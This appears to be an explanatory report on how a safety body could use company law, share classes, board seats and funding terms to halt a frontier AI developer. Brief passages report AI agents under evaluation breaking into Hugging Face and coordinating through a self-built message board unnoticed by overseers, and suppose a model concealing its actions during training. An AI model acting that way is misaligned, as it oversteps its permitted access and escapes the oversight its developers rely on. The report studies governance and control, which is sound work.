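# Corporate control structures that could let a safety body halt a frontier AI developer

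## How a company is controlled, and what it takes to halt one

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. Starting a training run (the weeks or months of computing that produce a model), giving the model to staff or selling it to the public is mostly a private business decision, and company law determines who may make it. Several developers have tried to give part of that decision to people whose job is safety. Here, a *safety body* is any trust, foundation, committee or outside organisation tasked with putting safety before profit at a developer. A *halt* means stopping a release, an internal deployment (the use of a model by the company's own staff) or a training run.

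In 2026, OpenAI paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). By November it had also paused internal training and held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company presented these halts as its own decisions. Whether a safety body could order a halt against management's wishes is a harder question, and the answer depends on how a company is controlled.

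### The parts of a Delaware company

OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are both Delaware corporations. In such a company, shareholders elect directors, who act together as the board. The board chooses the officers, the most senior of whom is the chief executive. The officers direct the staff, who operate the computers.

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business, or others manage it under the board's direction, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Other states have equivalent rules, according to Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, and under all of them the shareholders do not run the company. An investor with 60% of the votes cannot order an engineer to end a training run. She can usually remove the directors, elect others and wait for them to act. Training or releasing a model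 is a business decision, and *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its company law, says such decisions are generally left to the board. Some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's.

The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state. It creates the classes of shares and fixes their rights, and it can limit the board's powers or require a larger vote for particular acts. Section 102(d) of the Delaware Code lets most charter terms depend on a finding by an outside person or body, if the charter states how the finding affects those terms. A charter could therefore make a share's rights depend on the verdict of a safety evaluator that owns no part of the company. Bylaws are the internal rules on meetings, committees and officers, and they rank below the charter.

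A shareholder agreement is a contract that promises particular investors a say in a company's decisions. Lawyers have disputed how much control such contracts can grant. In the 2024 Moelis case, Vice Chancellor Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote that the statute prevails where market practice conflicts with it. The legislature loosened the rule later that year.

A share normally gives its holder both an economic stake, which is a claim on the company's profits or sale price, and control rights, such as the right to vote, to appoint or remove directors, or to refuse consent. Holders of common stock are paid last and can usually vote. Preferred stock carries extra rights that investors negotiate, such as payment ahead of common stockholders. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual bargain in a start-up, in which venture capital firms get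 preferred shares and board seats that give them a say in who runs the company.

A company can also separate voting control from economic ownership. Section 151 of the Delaware Code permits classes of stock with full, limited or no votes, and Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* gives the familiar example of technology founders whose shares carry ten votes each while the public's carry one. Anthropic has gone further, and the filing for its stock-market listing creates five classes of common stock and offers the public only one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Two of its shares carry voting power but no economic stake. A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and a single Class T share lets a trust elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial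 Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

The holders of such shares do not have to be investors. A nonprofit parent, such as the OpenAI Foundation, is an organisation with a mission and no owners that holds control rights over a company. In a trust, trustees hold property for a stated purpose or for other people; Anthropic's trustees hold the Class T share. A company can also write a mission into its charter by becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a type of for-profit company. Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both PBCs.

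### Five levels of authority

A safety body may hold any of five powers over a developer, and they tend to come from different legal instruments.

| Power | What the body can do | What normally supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | See test results, incident reports and systems | An access contract, a company policy or a board seat |
| To advise | Recommend a course that others may reject | A company policy or a committee's terms of reference |
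| To delay or block a release | Withhold an approval that the launch needs | A board resolution that delegates the decision, or a protective provision (a clause in the charter or a contract that forbids listed acts without a given holder's consent) |
| To stop a training run | Order work in progress to end | The board's own power to manage, or a committee's share of it |
| To replace the chief executive | Dismiss one and choose another | A majority of the board; at one remove, the right to appoint that majority |

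Outside evaluators mostly have only the first power. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that test AI systems, and promised them "deep access" to model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The announced terms cover access and publication. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) found that at most laboratories an outsider can "ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

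Advice is slightly stronger when a company must hear it before acting. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group and, above it, a committee of the Foundation's board. But in November the company said its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, wording that leaves the review optional.

Few AI developers' boards had power over releases in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve developers and found a board-level risk committee at only three. OpenAI shared the top score because its policy allowed the board to reverse a decision by management. At most of the others, the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead. Anthropic has since set up a two-member safety and risk committee of its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The resolution that creates such a committee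 determines what it can block. Delaware law lets a board give a committee, even one with a single director, nearly all of its managing powers or only a duty to read reports.

A body with a veto can block a release by doing nothing, because the release waits for approval, but a training run continues until somebody intervenes. Developers can change that default by requiring new approval at set points. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can continue. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), by November OpenAI required an approved safety case (a reasoned argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable) for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Whoever approves those cases can in practice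 halt the work, even if the company's charter doesn't give them that power.

The bylaws or the board set the terms on which the chief executive holds office, so dismissal normally takes a board majority. A body that appoints directors has only indirect power over the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, under the powers in the prospectus. The trust can elect and remove the directors who could dismiss him.

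A body can hold one of these powers without the others. A trust may be able to appoint a board majority without having the right to see test results, and an evaluator with full access to those results may have no vote. Replacing the chief executive is the most serious of the five powers and the clumsiest, because the training run may finish before a successor takes over.

### From a board vote to a stopped machine

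Suppose that a developer's own evaluators find that a model in training has begun to conceal its actions, and that some of the company's seven directors would want the run stopped. Those directors can act only if the finding reaches them. Directors mostly know what officers tell them, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on officers' reports in good faith. An officer who plays down the finding can therefore keep the board from considering a halt, without the directors having done anything wrong.

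If the news does reach the directors, they need a valid vote to order a halt. Under Delaware's default rules, four directors on a seven-member board make a quorum, and a majority of those present carries the motion. Four directors who agree can therefore meet by video call and order the halt, but if only three agree, the other four can block them by staying away and denying the meeting a quorum. A charter may change these thresholds by giving some directors more than one vote. Acting without a meeting requires the written consent of every director, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block it alone.

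The directors also have to define what they are stopping. Engineers can pause a training run and save the model as it stands, or abandon the run. If the order covers only one run, staff can still start a similar one.

The order then goes to the chief executive. It is easiest to obstruct at this stage because the board has no staff of its own at the computing cluster. The chief executive may obey at once, ask the directors to reconsider, or read the order narrowly and call for an orderly wind-down that lasts until the training run is nearly complete. If the chief executive openly refuses, the board has grounds for dismissal, but the directors must then find somebody who will give the instruction.

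Further down, a manager has to turn the order into a list of computing jobs to end. Raj reports that research computing at OpenAI is decentralised and changes often, which complicates this task. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single project under an act of Congress, offers one remedy. The project would appoint a contact who is the only intermediary needed to carry out a pause that technical staff request. Any staff member worried about an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a first, short halt, and longer pauses would need more senior approval.

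The last step in a halt, stopping the computers, takes little time compared with the human decisions that come before it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers research jobs in which a model generates output, including reinforcement learning. In pre-training, where a model learns from stored text, engineers would normally cancel the job through the cluster's scheduling software.

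A halt can also be reversed. In July 2026 OpenAI learned that its own AI agents, while under evaluation, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. OpenAI said in August that it then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. When a halt ends one workload at a time, a safety body has to follow dozens of small technical decisions, few of which will reach the board. The design for a centralised project would instead require the technical teams to present a safety case to the board before training resumed. This requirement protects the halt only while the same directors sit, because whoever elected them can usually remove them, and a new board can rescind the resolution immediately.

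### Four tests

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control (whether anyone can stop an AI system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should be stopped). In the chapters that follow, we apply four tests similar to theirs to each structure. Does the safety body learn of the danger in time? Can it act alone? Can anyone override or abolish it? Will the company obey it?

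The Hugging Face break-in is a poor result on the first test. Engineers at OpenAI saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat this lag of about two months as a measure of governance in its own right. OpenAI did not seem to know that its agents had built a message board and used it to collaborate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company has since expanded its monitoring. But a committee that depends on management for information cannot learn of a danger before management does, and in this case management recognised the danger late.

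A safety body can act alone if it can halt the company without the consent of anyone who would lose by the halt. A committee to which the board has delegated the decision can meet this test. A bloc of three directors out of seven does not, nor does a body whose order takes effect only when the chief executive countersigns it. Anthropic's trust partly meets the test because it can change the board's majority without the founders' votes, but it then needs the new directors to agree with it.

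*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how developers use their models internally, recommends an independent board to rule on internal deployment but concedes that the board's value depends on who can disband or overrule it. Internal teams are the most vulnerable. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, though OpenAI insists the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Whichever account is right, OpenAI did not need a shareholder vote to disband the team. A right attached to a class of shares is much harder to remove, because section 242 of the Delaware Code gives the class a separate vote on charter amendments that would harm its special rights.

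No document can settle the fourth test in advance. OpenAI's board had clear legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and did so in November 2023. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of some 700 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Obedience also depends on whether people expect the body to use its powers. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them, but it never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact", and they ask developers to rehearse one in front of independent observers. The figure they most want published is how many decisions changed after somebody objected, before a halt was necessary, and they would not score a safety body by its halts.

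## Liquidation preferences, profit caps and conditional funding

A developer that halts can lose customers, revenue or its lead over rivals, and any of these losses lowers the price a buyer would pay for the company. Shareholders rarely bear that loss in proportion to their holdings, because many negotiated protection when they invested. Those without protection lose more and have a stronger reason to resist a halt, whether or not they can vote on it.

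### The order of payment

A liquidation preference is the sum that preferred stockholders receive before common stockholders get anything. In most venture capital contracts, it is due when the business is sold to another company or closes. A halt does not trigger it, but shareholders who expect an eventual sale can work out how a halt would affect their part of the price.

The money from a company's sale is paid out in a fixed order. Creditors come first, including any remaining holders of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Preferred stockholders then collect their preferences. If there isn't enough money to cover them all, the charter determines whether one series of preferred stock is paid before another or all the series share the money. Common stockholders divide whatever remains.

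Preferred stockholders can usually exchange their shares for common stock, giving up the preference for a percentage of the price. With a *1x non-participating* preference, investors get either the sum they put in or the value of their percentage, but not both. They should convert when:

ownership share × sale price > liquidation preference

A *participating* preference pays investors their preference and then lets them share the remainder with the common stockholders, so they have no reason to convert. A *capped participating* preference works the same way until the investors' total payout reaches a ceiling. They convert only when their percentage of the sale price is worth more than the ceiling.

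Suppose investors put $10 billion into a debt-free developer in return for a 1x non-participating preference that they can convert into 20% of the company. They convert at any price above $50 billion, because 20% of $50 billion is $10 billion. This threshold equals the valuation at which they invested. In a company that has raised money at rising prices, the latest investors therefore have the highest threshold and are the first to take their preference instead of converting when the value drops.

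If the board now halts a release, and the company's value falls from $60 billion to $30 billion, the payouts change. Before the halt, the investors would have converted and received $12 billion, leaving $48 billion for the common stockholders. After it, the investors' 20% is worth only $6 billion, so they keep the preference and take $10 billion, leaving $20 billion for the common stockholders. The halt reduces the investors' payout by a sixth and the common stockholders' payout by nearly three-fifths.

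The result depends heavily on the form of the preference. The table gives the payout before and after the same halt, in billions of dollars.

| What the investors hold | Investors | Common stockholders |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in common stock, no preference | 12 → 6 | 48 → 24 |
| 1x non-participating | 12 → 10 | 48 → 20 |
| 1x participating, no ceiling | 20 → 14 | 40 → 16 |
| 1x participating, ceiling of $15 billion | 15 → 14 | 45 → 16 |

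Investors with an uncapped participating preference lose $6 billion, the same as with common stock, because they receive a fifth of every dollar above the preference. A cap reduces their loss to $1 billion. If the preference is non-participating, common stockholders bear all of any fall in value between $50 billion and $10 billion, and the investors bear all of any fall below $10 billion.

Many start-up employees hold common stock, or options to buy it at a fixed price, so they lack the protection of a liquidation preference. If the developer's staff own an eighth of the common stock, the halt reduces their holding from $6 billion to $2.5 billion. Options granted shortly before the halt may become worthless, because the fixed price now exceeds the value of the stock. Employees also have salaries and convictions, so these losses alone don't predict how they will behave, but they do mean that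 a safety body can meet more financially motivated resistance from staff than from investors.

Voting power need not match these payoffs. Holders of preferred stock commonly vote as if they had already converted it to common stock. The investors in the example would then have 20% of the votes both before and after the halt, although at $30 billion they would receive a third of the money. The charter could also give them no votes without changing any figure in the table.

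### How preferences divided the board of Trados

Directors often hold shares or represent someone who does, so a liquidation preference can divide a board. *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Vice Chancellor Laster, 2013) examined one such board, at a translation software company, after a trial. Venture capital funds had bought Trados's preferred stock from 2000 and taken seats on its board. By 2005 their preferences came to $57.9 million, including unpaid dividends.

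That year SDL, another company in the translation business, bought Trados for $60 million. Under the ordinary payout order, the common stockholders would have received $2.1 million. But the board had promised senior managers a share of any sale price, because the preferences were so large that the managers had little to gain from a sale through their own stock. The managers and some other employees took the first $7.8 million, the preferred stockholders got the remaining $52.2 million, and the common stockholders got nothing. In effect, the managers' support was paid for with about a tenth of the preferred stockholders' claim and the entire $2.1 million that would have gone to the common stockholders.

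Laster concluded that six of the seven directors were not disinterested and independent. Three represented funds that held preferred stock. Two were managers, who stood to receive $2.34 million and about $1.1 million under the plan. The sixth had long business ties to Sequoia, one of the funds, and owned preferred stock through his own investment firm. Because of these conflicts, the defendants had to prove that the sale was entirely fair, the strictest test in Delaware law.

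The directors sold Trados after its results had improved. In the last quarter of 2004 it had record revenue of $8.7 million and a record profit of $1.1 million. But a fund seeking a tenfold return in five years has little use for a slow-growing company, and Sequoia's director had told his partners to expect a "return [of] capital at best". When the new chief executive asked the funds for more money in September 2004, each declined. He arranged a $4 million credit line elsewhere, and Trados borrowed $2.5 million of it immediately. The business then improved enough for the company to delay borrowing the rest, but the directors had no interest in funding his plan to stay independent.

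The judgment includes an example by Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried that shows the conflict between preferred and common stockholders. A start-up has liquidation preferences of $50 million. In a year it will be worth either $90 million or nothing, with equal probability, and a buyer offers $45 million today. If the company sells, the preferred stockholders get all $45 million. If it waits, their expected payout is $25 million, half of their $50 million preference. The common stockholders get nothing from a sale, but their expected payout from waiting is $20 million, half of the $40 million that would remain after the preferences. The preferred stockholders would therefore vote to sell, and the common stockholders would vote to wait.

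Investors who prefer certainty could favour a halt. Suppose a release carries a small risk of an accident that would ruin the developer. Investors who will receive about the same sum across a wide range of sale prices gain little from a successful launch and lose a great deal if the company fails. Common stockholders collect most of the gain, so they may want to take the risk. But if the halt drags on, the investors who favoured it may press for a sale, and the buyer could replace the board that ordered it.

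In the Delaware case Trados, Laster held that once a company has honoured its contract with the preferred stockholders, directors should generally prefer the interests of the common stockholders. The Trados directors had followed an unfair process, but they still won. The common stock had no economic value before the sale under the company's own business plan, so Laster found it fair that the common stockholders received nothing.

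### Capped returns at OpenAI

A profit cap limits what investors can earn if a company does extremely well, whereas a liquidation preference protects them if it does badly. OpenAI tried a cap in March 2019, when it was a nonprofit that needed billions of dollars for computing. It announced a "capped-profit" partnership to raise the money (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for first-round investors, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

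The partnership agreements also dealt with the conflict that divided the Trados board. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake at once. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as whether to pay investors at all. That rule would probably have barred six of the seven Trados directors from voting. Investors signed a statement that OpenAI's duty to its Charter, its published statement of principles, came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

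Investors with capped stakes in OpenAI were notified that the company had no obligation to make a profit, according to *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), OpenAI's letter defending its later plans to California's attorney general. Employees held capped stakes too. When nearly all of them backed Altman against the board in November 2023, critics attributed the revolt to those stakes. OpenAI denies that the stakes were the reason.

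A cap changes an investor's attitude to a halt only when her returns are near it. An investor who has reached the cap gains nothing from further growth and can still lose money in a disaster, so she loses nothing by being cautious. An investor far below it has the same incentives as any other shareholder. Most investments never return anything close to 100 times the money invested, so OpenAI's first cap, set at that multiple, had little influence on day-to-day decisions. Lower caps in later rounds could have had more influence. But Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, says in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the company did not disclose those caps in detail. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many investors were close to their caps.

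Microsoft became the largest of the investors who joined after the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that these later investors would have different caps. Microsoft and OpenAI also agreed that Microsoft would be the preferred partner for selling any OpenAI technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the company could choose whether to license any given technology. According to press reports in 2023, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, then 49% up to a cap.

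This large economic stake came with almost no formal control. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, only a non-voting observer for less than a year, until July 2024. OpenAI told the attorney general that Microsoft had never controlled the company. OpenAI wrote this in its own defence, but the facts about the board seats are easy to check. Those facts don't settle how much influence Microsoft had, because it also supplied billions of dollars and the customised supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models. A developer that depends on one supplier for computing has to consider that supplier's reaction before it halts anything.

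OpenAI abolished the caps in its 2025 restructuring. In place of its claim to profits above the caps, the nonprofit received 26% of the new company and a warrant, which is a right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed, which could bias its safety committee's decisions on releases. The old arrangement also gave the nonprofit a large interest in OpenAI's success, but under the warrant it could lose the extra shares entirely if the share price rises too slowly.

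### Money that depended on a restructuring

The caps ended partly because investors had made their money conditional on a new structure. OpenAI told the attorney general in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to join its recent rounds, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". Investors in the October 2024 round could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI had not restructured within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led the 2025 round, announced that it could cut its commitment from $40 billion to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of that year.

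Critics can reasonably describe such terms as control without votes. A board that may lose $20 billion by refusing a change is not choosing freely, even though the investors have no right to outvote it. The funds in Trados had applied a simpler form of the same pressure by refusing to put in more money, which made a sale look like the obvious course. Events at OpenAI also fit the criticism, since the company accepted the conditions and then removed the caps that investors disliked.

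Investors did not, however, get everything in OpenAI's first proposal. In December 2024 the company proposed becoming a conventional public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit confined to charitable work in areas such as health care and education. In May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the nonprofit's board announced that it would keep control. Under the final settlement, the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors and has a committee that can halt releases. The board was thus able to reject a large part of the plan and still complete the restructuring. It isn't clear that the investors had ever insisted on removing the nonprofit, so this may not have been a defeat for them.

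The conditions are better described as bargaining power over a single decision, because they let investors attach a financial cost to the board's refusal to restructure. They gave investors no right to choose a director or release a model, and their force depended on how much OpenAI needed the money. Trados had found a lender when its investors refused to provide more funding, but no ordinary lender could easily replace tens of billions of dollars.

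Conditional funding could make it expensive for a developer to halt a release. Venture capital investors commonly use staged funding, paying in instalments as a company makes progress. Suppose an investor promises a developer $20 billion on condition that a new model goes on sale by December. A safety committee would still have the legal authority to block the release in November, but everyone in the company would know that doing so had cost $20 billion. The agreement could have this effect without mentioning safety, so anyone assessing a committee's independence would want to read the funding contracts as well as the charter.

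OpenAI made its own case for conventional equity, writing that its rivals could offer investors and employees "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests" but its 2019 structure did not. Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google had committed $75 billion. Computing needs had also grown quickly, and GPT-3 had required over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind for lack of money, companies with no charitable mission would develop AGI instead. A nonprofit's power to halt a developer matters only if that developer has enough money to stay near the frontier.

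The argument is strongest on the facts about fundraising, because OpenAI made those claims to a regulator that was reviewing its plans and could question them. It is weaker as a reason for removing the caps altogether, because investors who disliked a limit on their profits might still have accepted higher caps or a simpler, published version. Not For Private Gain regards the change as a loss to the public unless the nonprofit's shares and warrant are worth about as much as its old stake and its right to profits above the caps. Outsiders would need the terms of both to compare them.

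### What a stock-market listing changes

Liquidation preferences seldom survive a public offering. A start-up's charter normally converts all preferred stock into common stock automatically when the company lists its shares, if the offering is large enough or the price high enough. Investors accept this because they get shares they can sell on the open market, usually for more than they paid. Buyers on the exchange don't want earlier investors to be paid before them.

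Conversion also changes how investors and common stockholders share the loss from a halt. If the investors in the earlier example had converted at a listing, the fall from $60 billion to $30 billion would cut the value of their stake from $12 billion to $6 billion, three times their loss without conversion. The common stockholders' loss would shrink from $28 billion to $24 billion. A listing thus brings the two groups' interests closer together by giving the investors more reason to object to a halt.

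Anthropic was going through this change in November 2026. In July, Amazon still held preferred stock in the company and reported that its value had risen by $50.5 billion in one quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which cites Amazon's quarterly report. All five share classes in Anthropic's listing filing are common stock, so the preferred stock will presumably convert by the time the offering closes and lose its preferences.

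Anthropic had also borrowed through convertible notes. As its valuation rose, the shares that noteholders could claim became more valuable, and the company recorded an accounting charge of $72.4 billion in the first half of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year Has Nearly*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the notes effectively converted. Noteholders who convert give up a creditor's right to be repaid before shareholders and share in any loss from a halt.

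Not all of these investors will gain votes. Strategic partners hold most of the Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them, so a partner can have billions of dollars at risk in a halt but no say in electing directors. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a Class N share generally becomes an ordinary voting share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

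The end of the preferences probably makes little immediate difference. Press reports put Anthropic's likely valuation at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, and at that valuation nearly every earlier investor would choose to convert anyway. Laster cited research finding that preferences distort decisions most when a company is neither a failure nor a great success. Investors also have less power to attach conditions than they had at OpenAI in 2025, because by thezvi's account Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. But Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. A halt long enough to cut into its revenue would leave it looking for new money, and new investors could ask for preferences and conditions.

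## Rights to appoint and remove directors

A company can give a safety body the right to elect directors even if that body has invested nothing. Section 141(d) of the Delaware Code lets a charter entitle the holders of any class of shares to elect one or more directors. Because the charter also sets each class's economic stake, a single share with no claim on profits can elect most of a board. Anthropic's Class T share and the OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares carry such rights. Founders with high-vote stock instead win general board elections by outvoting other shareholders.

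In 1954 the film studio Allied Artists arranged to sell preferred stock whose holders would elect a majority of the directors if the company missed six quarterly dividends. It had missed six by September 1964, and the preferred stockholders elected the majority every year from then on. By 1973 a company named Kalvex controlled the studio through 52% of the preferred stock, although its holdings came to only about 7.5% of the studio's equity. A common stockholder sued, claiming that the directors were withholding dividends to stay in power. In *Baron v. Allied Artists Pictures Corporation*, Vice Chancellor Brown (1975) refused to order a new election because the charter left dividends to the directors' discretion and he found no fraud or gross abuse of that discretion.

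An AI developer could use the same device for safety, because section 151 of the Delaware Code allows a share class's voting rights to depend on an outside finding. A safety body might elect one director in normal times and a majority once an independent evaluator reports that a model has crossed a stated danger threshold. Investors would probably accept this more readily than giving the safety body permanent control. But the charter would have to name who decides that the emergency is over, to avoid the conflict of interest at Allied Artists, where the directors who held their seats because dividends were unpaid also decided when to pay them.

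### Removing directors and filling their seats

By default, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, with or without cause. If a class elected the director, only that class can remove her without cause. Other shareholders therefore can't dismiss a safety body's appointees merely for voting to halt a release. They can apparently still remove an appointee for cause, but Delaware courts set a high threshold for cause, according to Deal Lawyers. An honest vote for a halt is unlikely to meet it.

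If the company staggers its board, dividing the directors into two or three groups whose terms end in different years, shareholders can remove a director only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Companies use staggered boards to resist takeovers, since a buyer may have to wait through the 13 months that Delaware allows between annual meetings, as *Delaware Court Invalidates Commonly Used Corporate Classified Board Provision* (2016) explains. A staggered board can also delay a safety body. If its appointees serve staggered three-year terms and the charter doesn't allow removal without cause, it may have to wait years to replace a poor appointee.

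A Delaware charter can't simply bar the removal of directors without cause. VAALCO Energy tried this without a staggered board, and Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery struck the clause down. According to *Doubling Down on Plain Language* (2017), he allowed only the statute's two exceptions, a staggered board and cumulative voting, in which shareholders can put all their votes behind one candidate. A staggered board would give a safety body's directors job security, but it would also protect them from the body that chose them.

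When a director elected by a class of stockholders leaves, the remaining directors elected by that class can fill the seat, even if only one remains. Section 223 of the Delaware Code, which comes after *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, sets this default. The charter or bylaws can replace this default, so a safety body needs to check who fills its empty seats.

Even a shareholder with most of the votes can fail to change the board if they misapply these rules. In *Klaassen v. Allegro*, the board had dismissed a chief executive who owned nearly all the common stock and held a majority of the voting power. He signed a document to remove two directors and fill three seats. The court found that he had validly removed only one of the directors and had not validly filled the resulting vacancy.

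### Counting the votes on a seven-seat board

Suppose a safety body elects four of a developer's seven directors, and the other shareholders elect three, including the chief executive. Each director has one vote, and the default rules on quorum and majorities apply. The safety body's appointees propose to halt a training run, and every sitting director attends.

| Situation | For the halt | Against | Result |
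|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats occupied, appointees united | 4 | 3 | Passes |
| One appointee's seat vacant | 3 | 3 | Fails |
| One appointee disagrees | 3 | 4 | Fails |
| Other shareholders add two seats and fill them | 4 | 5 | Fails |

The four appointees make a quorum by themselves, so they can pass the motion even if the other directors walk out. If one resigns, the remaining three can't hold a valid meeting alone.

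A casting vote for the chief executive makes no difference to the halt motion, since a tied motion fails anyway. But if the board split 3–3 on a management proposal, the chief executive could use the casting vote to approve a release, resume a paused training run or take back powers that the board had delegated to a safety committee. The three appointees could prevent this by staying away, because the other three directors don't make a quorum either. However, they would have to miss every meeting until the safety body filled the vacancy.

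A dissenting appointee can defeat the motion to halt without voting against it. If she attends but abstains, the motion gets only three votes from the seven directors present. If she is absent, it gets three from six, which is still not a majority.

The last row of the table depends on who can change the size of the board. The bylaws normally set it, and shareholders with most of the general votes may be able to amend them. If the board grows to nine seats, the safety body's four directors are outnumbered and no longer make a quorum. If the charter fixes the number of directors, only a charter amendment can change it. A charter that gives the safety body a majority of the board, whatever its size, is safer still. The Allied Artists charter did this for preferred stockholders.

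Courts give some protection against such manoeuvres. Directors who interfere with an election by changing the size of their board must show that they were responding reasonably to a real threat, which Ionic's directors failed to do (McCarter & English's *Shrinking Board Causes Sizable Tension*). In Justia's *Johnston, et al. v. Pedersen, et al*, directors breached their duty of loyalty by issuing new voting stock to block a challenge, even though they honestly believed they were helping the company. Both cases concern actions by directors, so a safety body might have less protection against shareholders who vote to enlarge the board.

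A charter can prevent all three defeats in the table by giving each of the safety body's appointees two votes. Delaware law then counts majorities and quorums by votes instead of by number of directors. The four appointees would have eight votes out of eleven, and any three of them would have six, enough to make a quorum and pass a halt. If the other shareholders added two directors, the four appointees would still win by eight votes to five.

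### From a decision to a halt resolution

If the directors refuse to order a halt, the safety body has to replace enough of them to win the vote, which takes five steps.

1. The safety body's members learn of the danger and decide, under their own rules, to replace a director.
2. The body signs and delivers a written consent, a document that can remove the director and elect a successor without a shareholder meeting. This can take minutes. If the charter forbids written consents, shareholders have to hold a meeting with 10 to 60 days' notice, and the safety body can call one only if the charter or bylaws give it that right.
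3. The successor agrees to serve and studies the problem. Directors can inspect company records for purposes related to their role, and a court can order the company to cooperate.
4. A director or officer calls a board meeting in the way the bylaws require.
5. The board votes.

Replacing a director could take a day or two if a successor is ready and the charter allows quick action. A required shareholder meeting adds at least ten days, and a staggered board could add more than a year. The law firm Thompson Hine's *Avoiding Tripwires* notes that a company's own documents often determine how long this takes, so the process could take months longer at one developer than at another with identical appointment rights.

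A safety body can also arrange a director's removal in advance. Section 228 lets a shareholder sign a consent that takes effect on a future event, provided the event occurs within 60 days. A trust could sign a consent to replace a director if the company releases a named model, and renew it every 60 days. The company would then know that releasing the model would lead to that director's replacement.

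The fourth step limits how much the new majority can rely on surprise. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, describes a case in which three directors met without two colleagues and voted to remove them as officers. The bylaws allowed removal at any time, but the court held the vote invalid because the directors had not received fair notice of the agenda. Directors who call a special meeting to halt a training run would probably have to tell the chief executive why, which would give managers time to prepare their opposition.

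A legal challenge can leave people unsure who is on the board. On January 5, 2026, stockholders of Xonar, a private security technology company, signed consents removing Gregory Freiberg as a director. He sued, arguing that the company had miscalculated the shareholdings and that the signers lacked a majority. On January 27, two other significant stockholders signed. In September, Chancellor McCormick ruled that the later consents counted, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Chancery Counts Stockholder Consents Obtained Post-Litigation In Majority Vote Removing Director* (2026). Stockholders can sign on different days as long as the company receives enough consents within 60 days of the first.

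Delaware Litigation's account of the case explains that a removal takes effect when the company receives the consent that completes the majority. McCormick did not need to decide whether the January 5 consents were enough by themselves to remove Freiberg. If they weren't, he was still a director for about three more weeks and could have challenged any board decision made without him in that time.

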